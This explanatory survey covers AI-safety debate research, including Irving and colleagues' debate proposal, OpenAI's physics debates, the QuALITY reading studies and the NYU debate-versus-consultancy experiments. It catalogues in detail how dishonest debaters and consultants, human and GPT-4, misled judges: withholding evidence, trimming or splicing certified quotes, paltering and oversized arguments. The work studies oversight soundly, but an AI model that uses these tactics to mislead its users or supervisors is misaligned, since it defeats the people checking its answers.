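# Deception tactics people use when arguing for a false answer

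## What counts as a deception tactic, and how can the tactics be sorted?

A deception tactic is a way of making a false answer look true to someone who has to judge it and knows less than the person arguing for it. Lawyers, salespeople and propagandists have long used such tactics. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have a newer reason to study them, because people increasingly have to judge answers from AI systems that have information they lack, and a wrong answer can come with a persuasive argument.

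*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at New York University in which people answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. One question was about "Muck Man", a story in which doctors turn people into "changelings" by altering their bodies so that they can live on hostile planets. The person answering had to decide whether the main benefit of becoming a changeling was superhuman powers or, correctly, efficient labor and a reduced prison sentence. Their only adviser had read the story, and the experimenters had told the adviser to argue for superhuman powers.

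The adviser used real quotations, including the fragment "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". But the adviser left out the next part of the story, in which the planetary development companies can recruit few people even at high pay, and a law lets convicts serve one year as a changeling in place of five in rehabilitation. The adviser acknowledged that the hero wanted a shorter sentence but treated this as a side benefit. After five exchanges, the questioner gave the wrong answer a 75% probability. The adviser mentioned the law only when asked directly whether almost everyone on these planets was a prisoner. The questioner kept pressing and eventually got the answer right, which Michael and colleagues call atypical for such sessions.

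### The judge, the experts and the debate proposal

The person who must choose an answer is the judge. The expertise gap is the knowledge and abilities that the experts have and the judge lacks, and in this experiment the researchers created it by hiding the story from the judge. In a consultancy, the judge has one adviser, the consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge does not know when. In a debate, two experts who have both read the story argue for opposing answers, the honest debater for the correct one and the dishonest debater for the false one. Each debater may write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes, which the software highlights so that the judge knows they are verbatim. For a story of average length, one round can reveal at most 1.8% of the text.

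*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a way to supervise AI systems trained on questions whose answers no human can check directly. In its zero-sum game, two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent that plays to win will learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie.

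Their everyday example is a choice of vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge's opinion may change after each reply, but the judge only has to follow the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, rather than survey all the facts about both places.

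Irving and colleagues made the hope precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classes problems by the computing resources they need. In the analogy, the judge is a fast (polynomial-time) procedure H. Alone, H can answer only questions in the class P. If one expert supplies a proof for H to check, H can answer questions in NP. With two experts, Alice and Bob, the answer to a question q is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) holds, meaning that Alice has some statement x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob makes. With polynomially many rounds, H can answer questions in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

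Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a dispute. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. They keep splitting the disputed half in the same way. If the original number has n binary digits, about n splits reduce the dispute to whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. This works only if Bob knows which half has the false count, Alice's claims keep the same meaning from round to round, and the judge decides by the final test rather than by who sounds better. Deception tactics mostly work by breaking one of these conditions.

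In the first experiment, which used no words, two programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed it one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge, which had to recognize it. One player was honest and the other was lying. Neither could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which true pixels to show. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate, provided the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When the liar could leave the digit open and win on any wrong guess, the judge's accuracy in debate was 74.4%. Successful lies tended to be claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that a seemingly neutral rule helped the liar. Players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would be bright.

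The practical motive has since grown more specific. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that AI has advanced fastest where a program can check the output, as in much of coding, and lags in fields such as creative writing and experimental design. Training in those fields depends on human labels, which are expensive, or on ratings by other models, which the model being trained can learn to exploit. An oversight protocol, a set of rules by which a less informed judge supervises a better informed expert, would have to give reliable verdicts there.

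### Lies, half-truths and omissions

Lying is saying something the speaker believes is false so that someone else will believe it. Lies are easy to catch given the evidence, but much of what misled the judge of "Muck Man" was not lying in this sense. A speaker can also withhold information the judge needs, palter (mislead using only true statements), or be deliberately obscure, speaking so vaguely or at such length that the listener cannot work out what the claim is or whether it is true.

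Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) give an example close to paltering in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They paid writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories, using supporting excerpts. For a question about what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot, one writer had to argue for a wrong answer, Si's behavior at a banquet where his employers gave him a gold watch. The writer quoted three genuine passages, including one in which Si "would have preferred something a bit more tangible in the way of reward", and concluded that Si did not care for symbols of prestige. Wanting a better present is poor evidence of humility, but a judge who checks the excerpts will find them all in the story, because only the writer's interpretation is misleading.

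The usual framework for such cases comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. He held that conversation works because listeners assume that speakers are cooperating, and he split that assumption into four maxims, which the linguistics reference entry *Cooperative principle* lists in full. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should say what is true and backed by adequate evidence. Under quantity, they should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Relation calls for relevance, and manner for clarity, brevity and order. In 1992 the communication researcher Steven McCornack built Information Manipulation Theory on Grice's remark that someone who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead. A lie violates quality, while the clipped quotation in "Muck Man" violates quantity. The violation has to be covert, because a listener who notices that a speaker has dodged the question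 learns something from the dodge.

McCornack reached this conclusion by putting students in situations that tempt people to lie and asking what they would say, whereas earlier researchers had told participants either to lie or to tell the truth. The typical reply mixed true and false elements. An older study had a similar result. Turner, Edgley and Olmstead (1975), in *Information control in conversations*, asked people to record an important conversation and classify their own remarks. The speakers classed 61.5% of their remarks as less than completely honest, including half-truths, secrets, exaggerations and diversions as well as lies.

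Scott Jacobs and colleagues objected in 1996 that a list of broken maxims does not explain how the false belief forms. The objection is a good one, particularly for paltering, where the listener assumes cooperation, fills in what the speaker left unsaid, and so reaches the false conclusion. McCornack later agreed that the 1992 scheme was not really a theory. *Information Manipulation Theory 2* (McCornack, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) treats deception as quick problem-solving during speech. A speaker who reaches an awkward fact mid-sentence drops or alters it, whichever is easier. On this account, leaving facts out should be the most common form of deception.

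That prediction has not been settled. Morrison and colleagues ran the first formal test of the revised theory in *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), with data from two institutions. In deceptive messages, they found that falsehood was more common than obscurity, which was more common than irrelevance, but their ranking did not include omission. So it is safe to say that "most deception is not outright falsehood" if this means that deceptive messages are seldom entirely false, but not if it means that false statements are rare.

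Listeners are more alert to some violations than to others. McCornack and Timothy Levine found that people rate false information as the most deceptive of the four kinds. When Lorrita Yeung and colleagues repeated the work in Hong Kong in 1999, participants counted falsehood and irrelevance as deceptive, but not omission or obscurity. Listeners may therefore not think that someone who misleads by leaving things out has done anything wrong.

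### Arguing an assigned side

A debater whom an experimenter has assigned to a false answer deceives through particular moves, such as cutting a quotation short or denying that a passage exists, and not merely by arguing for that answer. The judge knows that one of the two debaters has the wrong side, so arguing that side deceives nobody about the debater's beliefs. Likewise, everyone in a courtroom knows that a defense lawyer who argues for acquittal isn't claiming to believe that the client is innocent.

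"Honest" and "dishonest" therefore describe the side a debater argues, and a debater on either side can make both true and false statements. In one of the New York debates, the question was about the specialties of two doctors in a story, and the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The specialties are plainly given in the story as medicine and surgery, so the question writer had made a mistake. The dishonest debater first told the judge that neither answer was correct and quoted the proof. The honest debater, defending "Unknown", falsely claimed that the doctors had no specialties and split their tasks equally. The judge leaned 60% towards "Unknown", which counted as a correct verdict in the experiment.

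Researchers disagree about whether to assign sides. Irving and colleagues intended their agents to choose their own answers, even the same answer, so that no agent would earn a reward specifically for fooling the human. In their experiments, they assigned one agent to lie as a test, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, then it is the best strategy and training should find it. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy look worse than it is, and debate look better by comparison. When they let one model write its own answer and a critic agree or disagree, debate still helped in three of their five pairings of models. Michael and colleagues defend assigning sides as a deliberate worst case, representing a system that has learned from human approval to sound truthful.

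Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Forced advocacy cannot show how often a system would mislead its supervisor if left to itself, but it is the better method for finding out which tactics exist, because it gives a capable person a reason to look for them.

### Six families of tactics

Grice's maxims classify what a speaker does to information, but classifying tactics by what the judge was unable to do is more useful for stopping deception. Inventing a line from the story and trimming a real one both tamper with the evidence, but certifying quotes stops only the invention. The judge of "Muck Man" needed the surrounding text to detect the trimming. The tactics fall into six families when sorted by the ability the judge lacked.

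| Family | What the judge cannot do | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | See all the evidence | A car seller shows the inspection page on the brakes and keeps back the page on the engine. |
| Evasion and shifting meaning | Fix what the speaker meant | A builder promises a house "finished" by June, and in July explains that this meant the outside walls. |
| Oversized arguments | Check every step | An accountant defends a valuation with a 300-page model that contains one bad assumption. |
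| Pretended doubt | Tell real doubt from pretended doubt | A witness who remembers a meeting perfectly well claims to have no clear memory of it. |
| Manipulated trust | Tell who is trustworthy | An adviser confesses to a trivial slip in order to seem candid, then accuses the opponent of lying. |
| Playing on the judge | Set aside prior beliefs and habits | A prosecutor with a weak case against a teenager leans on what the jury already thinks of teenagers. |

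Lying has no row of its own because a false statement succeeds only while the judge lacks one of these abilities, usually the ability to see the contrary evidence or to tell which expert to trust. The remedy depends on which ability is missing. A single speech can also belong to several families. The consultant in "Muck Man" withheld the law about convicts. When the judge asked what it meant that a doctor had been "assigned to his case", the consultant answered with a guess that explained nothing. One can separate such tactics by imagining giving the judge one ability at a time and checking which tactics would stop working.

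Some cases are still hard to classify. A debater who misreads the story and sincerely argues for a false answer is making a mistake, but to the judge it looks exactly like a tactic. In the oversized family, the liar may know that the argument is wrong somewhere without knowing where.

### What debates, courts and misinformation research can show

Debate experiments are useful for studying deception because the researchers know who defended the false answer and whether the judge accepted it, and they have the full transcript. The answer key has some errors, as the two doctors show. From the debaters' own ratings of the questions, Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time. The small number of debaters is a bigger limitation. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, produced the 154 human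 debates and 96 human consultancies. Michael and colleagues concede that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. They also tested only one kind of expertise gap, in which the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Irving and colleagues had recommended using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better, because experts who reason far better than their judges are hard to arrange in a laboratory. Such experts may have tactics that an undergraduate who has only read more does not.

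Trial lawyers have refined their methods over generations, against opponents with every reason to expose them, and critics have documented those methods. Michael and colleagues quote Frankel's 1977 complaint about trial lawyers' "tricks, devices, dodges, and strategems". They also cite Findley on "trial by ambush", a form of withholding in which one side keeps evidence secret until the other has no time to answer it. But there is usually no independent way to check whether a verdict is correct, so a lawyer's winning record can't show whether the tactics were effective or the cases were strong. Differences in money and access, which Findley says favor the prosecution in American criminal cases, make it even harder to judge tactics by their results. Courtroom practice is therefore good evidence that a tactic exists and that professionals think it worth using, but weak evidence of how often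 it makes a judge decide wrongly.

Research on misinformation studies real falsehoods and very large audiences, at a scale that neither of the others can approach. It seldom includes a judge who must choose between two answers after hearing both sides. People who meet a false claim online may ignore it, half believe it or pass it on as a joke. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021) complain that work describing false and misleading content has mostly not examined whether the content changes attitudes or behavior. Still, this research is useful for studying the family of tactics that plays on prior beliefs, because its audiences often already hold views, unlike most judges in the New York experiments. Michael and colleagues chose obscure fiction so that judges would come without opinions, and in 91% of debates the judge's starting estimate lay between 45% and 55%. Those debates could reveal little about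 what a liar can do with a judge who already has a view.

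## How often do human liars fool a judge?

A judge who guesses at random between two answers will pick the false one half the time, so a liar's success rate means little unless we know how often the same judge would be wrong without the liar. Three sets of experiments with human debaters each compared the judges against a different baseline, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

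### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

The earliest experiments took place at the AI company OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The judge was at a disadvantage because they understood less physics than the debaters, not because the experimenters hid any text from them.

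The team first planned a conventional study in which debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters, and paid online workers would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The team would compare these verdicts with the workers' guesses before reading anything, and with their answers after reading one explanation, which might be right or wrong. The team dropped the plan, partly because such workers tend to rush, and switched to better judges who could also talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with "very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour, because the dishonest debaters could often move away from the weak part of their argument.

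Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy rate for these debates. Their target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and for everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a basic disadvantage. This was quicker to check than a statistical comparison, which suited a team that wanted to find failures, change the rules and try again. They also deliberately looked for questions on which debate should have worked but didn't. The OpenAI work therefore doesn't measure how often a typical liar beats a typical judge, but it does show that capable people could make a false answer seem plausible to capable judges.

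The judges remained a concern. *Debate update*, a follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes a screening test that admitted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, since a judge who already knows the physics doesn't need the debate. Barnes and Christiano also wrote much more elaborate rules, but they still could not stop a liar from building a long argument whose error neither side can locate.

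### Reading questions against the clock

Parrish and colleagues ran a study closer to the one OpenAI had set aside, with many judges, a fixed format and a baseline. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers each argued for one answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts. A writer earned $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong answer the writer had defended, but only $0.10 for a correct one, because false answers are harder to defend. The experimenters did not say which answers were false, so the writers had to work that out from the story.

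The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could see the whole story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had excerpts, and in the third they had both excerpts and arguments. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. For about half of the questions, the wrong option was one that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading, but this made no measurable difference to accuracy.

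One obvious explanation was that neither writer could answer the other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals by ten hired writers to the existing arguments. The experimenters kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, and let them abstain. With only the story and excerpts, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experimenters then changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14% whether or not judges saw the arguments, but judges abstained on about a fifth of the questions.

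Two people rated a sample of the arguments, giving an average of more than 7 out of 10, so poor writing does not seem to explain these results. They rated the arguments for correct answers higher than those for false ones, but the better arguments still didn't help the judges.

### The New York debates

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, and they compared debate with consultancy rather than with a judge working alone. They also chose hard questions. Most readers with 45 seconds to look at the story had answered them incorrectly, all readers with unlimited time had answered them correctly, and the answers depended on more than a sentence or two of the story.

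Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's. The software held back each speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have given them away. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop or continue. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. Leaving the length charge aside, a judge who gives 90% to the correct answer scores −0.15, and one who gives 90% to the false answer scores −3.32. Confident mistakes are therefore very expensive, and judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Debaters were scored on the probability that the judge gave to their answer,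 with no charge for length, since a charge might tempt a debater who expected to lose to get it over with.

The team ran 413 sessions, 163 of them with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as the expert. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. If the two protocols were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

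Human consultants defending a false answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, as the design intended, they fooled the judge about 19 times. Judges got about 25 consultancies wrong in total, so they must have disbelieved an honest consultant in the other six or so. In debates, the false answer won about 16% of the time.

Consultancy looks worse by score than by accuracy. Consultancy judges were right three-quarters of the time but averaged −1.24, which is worse than they would have scored by flipping a coin at the start. They lost at most 0.2 for using four rounds, and the rest for being confident in wrong answers. Debate judges averaged −0.89, slightly better than a coin flip, and were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

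### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | What the judge could do | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Understanding of physics | Talk to the debaters, for about an hour | A target of over 90% | Unreliable, no rate given |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Time | Search the story for 90 seconds | The same task without arguments | No gain |
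| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Time | Search the story for five minutes, or abstain | The same task without arguments | 72.2% against 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | Question both debaters for as many rounds as wanted | A single consultant | 84% against 74% |

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a benefit when the earlier reading experiments had not. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from skimming than from the arguments, and so pay the arguments little attention. Their judges could also ask questions. Finally, any debate might go on for another round, so a debater who lied always risked having to defend the lie, whereas the freelance writers never had to answer a rebuttal.

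These reasons are plausible, but the change of baseline matters at least as much. In the one-turn study, judges did best when they saw well-chosen excerpts without any arguments, and the New York experiment didn't include that condition. Some of the 84% may therefore be due to the quotations and not to the arguing. The amount of quotation can't be the explanation, because consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average against 3.5%. The difference is that in a debate, someone who wants the judge to find the right answer always chooses half of the quotations.

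The two results are compatible because arguments added nothing when judges could look at the story themselves, while a second expert helped when judges had only the experts to rely on.

The physics debates are harder to reconcile with the New York ones. Quoting the right passage often ends a dispute about a story, but there is no passage to quote in a dispute about buoyancy. The teams also had different standards. An accuracy of 84% would have missed OpenAI's target, although because of errors in the New York answer key, even a perfect judge would barely have met it.

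### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions, often more than one per session. They published only percentages, but the counts are easy to recover. Every figure for consultancies is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 sessions, and the figures for debates fit 24. Those totals also match the overall accuracies of 74% for consultancies and 84% for debates.

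| Cause | Wrong consultancies (of 25) | Wrong debates (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 13 (52%) | – |
| Honest expert failed to present important evidence when needed | 5 (20%) | 11 (46%) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 5 (20%) | 9 (38%) |
| Dishonest expert played to the judge's false intuition | 6 (24%) | 7 (29%) |
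| Judge stopped after one round | 2 (8%) | 6 (25%) |
| Experts did not respond to each other | 0 | 5 (21%) |
| Judge misread the question | 1 (4%) | 4 (17%) |
| Judge relied on the honest expert's superficial behavior | 2 (8%) | 3 (13%) |
| Faulty question | 1 (4%) | 3 (13%) |
| Judge stopped right after switching sides | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |
| Rhetoric and style swayed the judge | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
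| Honest expert said something false and got caught | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |
| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 0 | 2 (8%) |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Session was confusing | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |

There were so few sessions that the smaller entries are close to anecdotes, since 8% is two cases and 4% is one. Four of the paper's authors did the tagging, and all four had also been debaters and judges, so some of them may have been explaining their own defeats.

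Dishonest consultants, who argue without an opponent, deceived the judge about 19 times, mostly by withholding evidence. In 13 of those cases, about two-thirds, the judge failed to extract the evidence. In a debate, the opponent can supply what the liar leaves out, but in 11 of the 24 debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had useful evidence and failed to use it well.

Judges caused many of the other errors in debates. In eight of the 24 errors, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could reply to the point that had persuaded them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations, which would be easy to do, but they did not test it.

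### Comparison with ordinary lie detection

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time, without special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so liars fooled them 53% of the time.

The gap between those two figures reflects a habit of believing people. The judges in this analysis called about 57% of all messages true, according to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*. Experience seems to help very little. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that both novices and people who meet liars professionally, such as police officers and court judges, score between 53% and 55%. According to *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, a later analysis of 247 samples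 by Bond and DePaulo found negligible differences between individuals in the ability to tell lies from truths. Speakers differed more in how believable they were.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the 54% accuracy figure. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* argues against treating it as proof that people can't detect lies, since the result is far too consistent to be chance and the effect is moderate when measured in standard deviations (d = 0.41). A reanalysis, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), notes that almost all of these studies use equal numbers of lies and truths. This affects overall accuracy because people correctly identify 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. At those rates, accuracy would be about 60% if only one message in ten were a lie, and 47% if every message were a lie.

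The New York judges did better than this, rejecting the false answer in about 60% of dishonest consultancies and 84% of debates. Several advantages could explain this without any greater skill at reading people. The judges knew that a consultant had an even chance of being dishonest, which should have made them less inclined to believe what they were told. They could ask follow-up questions and read quotations they knew to be genuine. They also learned the correct answer after every session and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The comparison suggests that judges resist lies better when they have evidence and time to check it.

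The judge's skill may also matter more under these conditions. The two best New York judges judged 36 human debates between them and made no mistakes, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. But each judged only a small number of debates, so some of the difference between judges must be luck.

### The dispute over the New York result

The paper quickly drew skepticism online. habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]* posted the abstract on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One commenter replied that academic incentives guaranteed a positive spin on any result, and that readers should treat this one as negative in practice. The commenter objected that the paper reported only one significant difference in accuracy among its four conditions, at p = 0.04, apparently without correcting for the number of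 comparisons. The commenter was not optimistic about debate but had still expected a larger effect.

The charge of inevitable spin is weak because, as another commenter noted, some of the same researchers had already published two papers with "does not help" or "doesn't help" in the title. Michael answered the statistical complaint by saying that the team had always treated human debate against human consultancy as the main comparison and expected a difference there. Michael agreed that they had made no correction and wished they had more data, but each debate took about two person-hours. The story took only about half an hour to read, which kept the expertise gap small, and a persistent judge could learn a lot by questioning a consultant. Both would make it harder for debate to show an advantage.

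The critic was right that the evidence is thin. On the counts above, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. If judges had got one more debate wrong, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.06. Michael and colleagues also didn't begin the consultancies until June 2023, four months into data collection. By then, participants were experienced at judging debates but still learning how to question a consultant, which could have made consultancy look worse than it is.

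A second author, defending the result, mentioned that the two judges with perfect records were Michael and the commenting author. The other judges were right in about 94 of 118 debates, or 80%. Removing the two best performers will always lower an average, and the paper's analysis still finds a significant gap after allowing for differences between judges, but only just (p = 0.0487). Debate probably helped these judges, but the ten-point figure seems too uncertain to be given much weight. The finding that debates were shorter is much more secure (p < 0.0001).

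habryka had a different puzzle. A dishonest consultant who refuses to say anything should leave the judge guessing, and so win half of the time, which is better than the 40% that the consultants actually managed. Michael explained that the judge can see which answer the consultant is defending. A consultant who won't argue for it gives the game away, and the judge picks the other answer.

The dispute over assigned sides also applies to this result. In a later exchange under *When does debate help a weak judge*, Michael, who still prefers the adversarial test, accepted that a consultant that chooses its own answer seems more realistic in some ways. If such a consultant usually chose correctly, judges who trusted it would do better than 74%, leaving less room for debate to improve their accuracy.

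### Were the liars good enough?

How often a lone liar succeeds depends heavily on who is lying. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges did better when GPT-4 was lying than when it was honest, perhaps because they could tell from its clumsy lies which side it was on. Testing only GPT-4 would have made consultancy look fairly safe.

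Michael and colleagues conclude that the same comparison suggests, encouragingly, that debate improves as the experts do. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans lowered accuracy in consultancies from 80% to 74% but raised it in debates from 78% to 84%. However, this trend is based on only two points, and neither AI figure differs significantly from the human ones. The replacement also improved both the honest debaters and the liars, so it can't show what would happen if further skill helped liars more than it helped their opponents.

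The New York liars may have fallen short of what people can do. They were experienced at arguing, since the researchers had hired half of the university's debate team, as one of the researchers says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. But their main incentive to lie well was a place on a leaderboard, and they argued about short stories, where an alert opponent could refute a false answer with one quotation. Reading the transcripts can't settle whether they missed better strategies. As Michael and colleagues point out, a reader would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater would have found a reply.

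The OpenAI experiments came closer to testing this, because the team tried to break its own rules and kept changing the tactics and the questions until something failed. The team found dishonest strategies that worked on careful judges, in a subject where quotations could not settle the matter. In the New York experiments, liars succeeded 40% of the time when alone with the judge and 16% of the time when an opponent was present. These rates are therefore better read as what competent liars achieved under conditions that favored the judge than as a limit on what liars can achieve. Barnes and colleagues wrote that even if they found rules that withstood the most devious human debaters, they might well remain unsure whether the same rules would hold against a debater with more than human skill.

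## How do liars mislead with true quotations and true statements?

Dishonest consultants in the New York experiment usually won by keeping evidence from the judge, even though every passage they certified was genuine. Michael and colleagues published two human sessions on the same question. The same false answer won without an opponent and lost with one. The question is about "The Cool War", a spy comedy in which Pashkov, a Russian agent, goes to Stockholm to kidnap and replace an American colonel and sells ammunition to two Cuban agents there. The judge had to decide why he sold it to them. The correct answer is that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the false one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

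The evidence for the correct answer is scattered across three places. During the sale, Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table. Later, he leaves it on the front seat of a stolen car at the hospital where the colonel is staying. Near the end, an officer reports the Cubans' arrest and adds that they claim to have been "framed by a fat little Russian", which fits Pashkov, who is short and fat.

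### The false answer without an opponent

The consultant relied on Pashkov's remark on entering the Cubans' room, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," and called it an explicit statement of motive. But Pashkov is talking to customers, and a salesman might say that whatever his reason for selling. The judge seems to have sensed this and stayed at 50% for four rounds.

The judge then asked what a dishonest debater would quote in support of the other answer. The consultant agreed at once, but spent most of that round's certified text on a joke about plastic surgery. The consultant then quoted the report of the Cubans' arrest, but the certified quote stopped mid-sentence and the consultant typed the rest by hand, saying the quote space had run out. The consultant left out the Cubans' claim, a few words later in the story, that a Russian had framed them. Instead, the consultant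 wrote that the police had caught the Cubans leaving their hotel, which none of the quoted text supports, and called them Pashkov's partners.

| Round | What the consultant supplied | Judge's probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The sale, and the remark about a "disturbance" | 50% |
| 5 | The arrest, without the Cubans' explanation | 30% |
| 6 | A plot summary without the planted invoice | 50% |
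| 7 | The opening of the story | 50% |
| 8 | The end of the story | 54% |
| 9–10 | The "disturbance" remark again | 50% |
| 11 | Quotes to show that the seller was the real Pashkov | 40% |

The plot summary in round six includes a quotation that begins fewer than thirty words after the sentence in which Pashkov plants the invoice. The judge had read in round three that Pashkov pocketed the invoice, but could not see why this mattered without the later scene. The consultant more or less met every request except the most important one, which was for the best evidence on the other side. The judge finally wrote that evidence might be hidden, but still gave the false answer 60%.

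### The same answer with an opponent

The honest debater quoted the line about the "fat little Russian" in the opening speech. The judge still lowered their confidence in the correct answer from 50% to 30%, mistakenly thinking the honest debater hadn't mentioned weapons. In the second round, the honest debater explained what the ambulance had to do with the plan and showed that Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. The judge reread the speeches, apologized and raised their confidence to 60%.

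In the third round, the honest debater quoted the sentence in which Pashkov "dropped the invoice he had lifted from the Cubans", and then the officer's report of finding it. The judge had twice asked the dishonest debater for the full text around the "disturbance" remark. The dishonest debater now supplied part of it, including the sentence in which the invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket. The judge put 99% on the correct answer, noting that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater had not contested any of it.

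The judge had the missing line from the start but understood it only after two more rounds, an explanation and a second piece of evidence. If this judge had stopped after one round, as some judges did, the liar would have won even though the judge already had the line.

Michael and colleagues chose these sessions to make the point and label them "cherry-picked", so they can't measure how much an opponent helps on average. The liar's skill matters too. When GPT-4 defended the same false answer in a debate, it quoted the planted invoice itself and argued that framing the Cubans would also cause trouble for the Americans. The judge settled on the correct answer with 65% confidence.

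### What certified quotes leave open

Certification does stop one kind of cheating, which is altering a quotation. In round four the "Cool War" consultant typed an uncertified line, "Give the Cubans enough and make sure they stay in town". Certified fragments from a GPT-4 session on the same question show that the original says "enough to expect". The original wording suggests that someone is stringing the Cubans along, which fits the scapegoat answer better. The judge could not have known about the change, but sensibly asked for only highlighted text from then on.

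A debater still controls how much a highlighted quote reveals, because the software checks only the words inside each excerpt, not where the excerpt begins or ends or how the debater joins it to the next one. In a debate about a story called "The Avenger", the dishonest debater used the verified quote "I", left out the next word, typed "would" in its place, and then used the verified quote "use your people to further my knowledge". This may have been a harmless change of tense, but a debater could drop a "not" in the same way, and the sentence would still look almost entirely genuine.

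Highlighting can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In "Cosmic Yo-Yo", another of the stories, the dishonest debater argued that a character's grandfather had bought an asteroid for her. Every certified quote in the opening speech was just somebody's name. The judge noticed that none of them supported the claim and ended up 99% confident in the correct answer.

### Asking for the surrounding text

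The obvious way to check a suspicious excerpt is to ask what comes before and after it. The New York software made this easier by numbering each quote's position and listing all the quotes in story order beside the transcript, so a judge could see where the gaps were.

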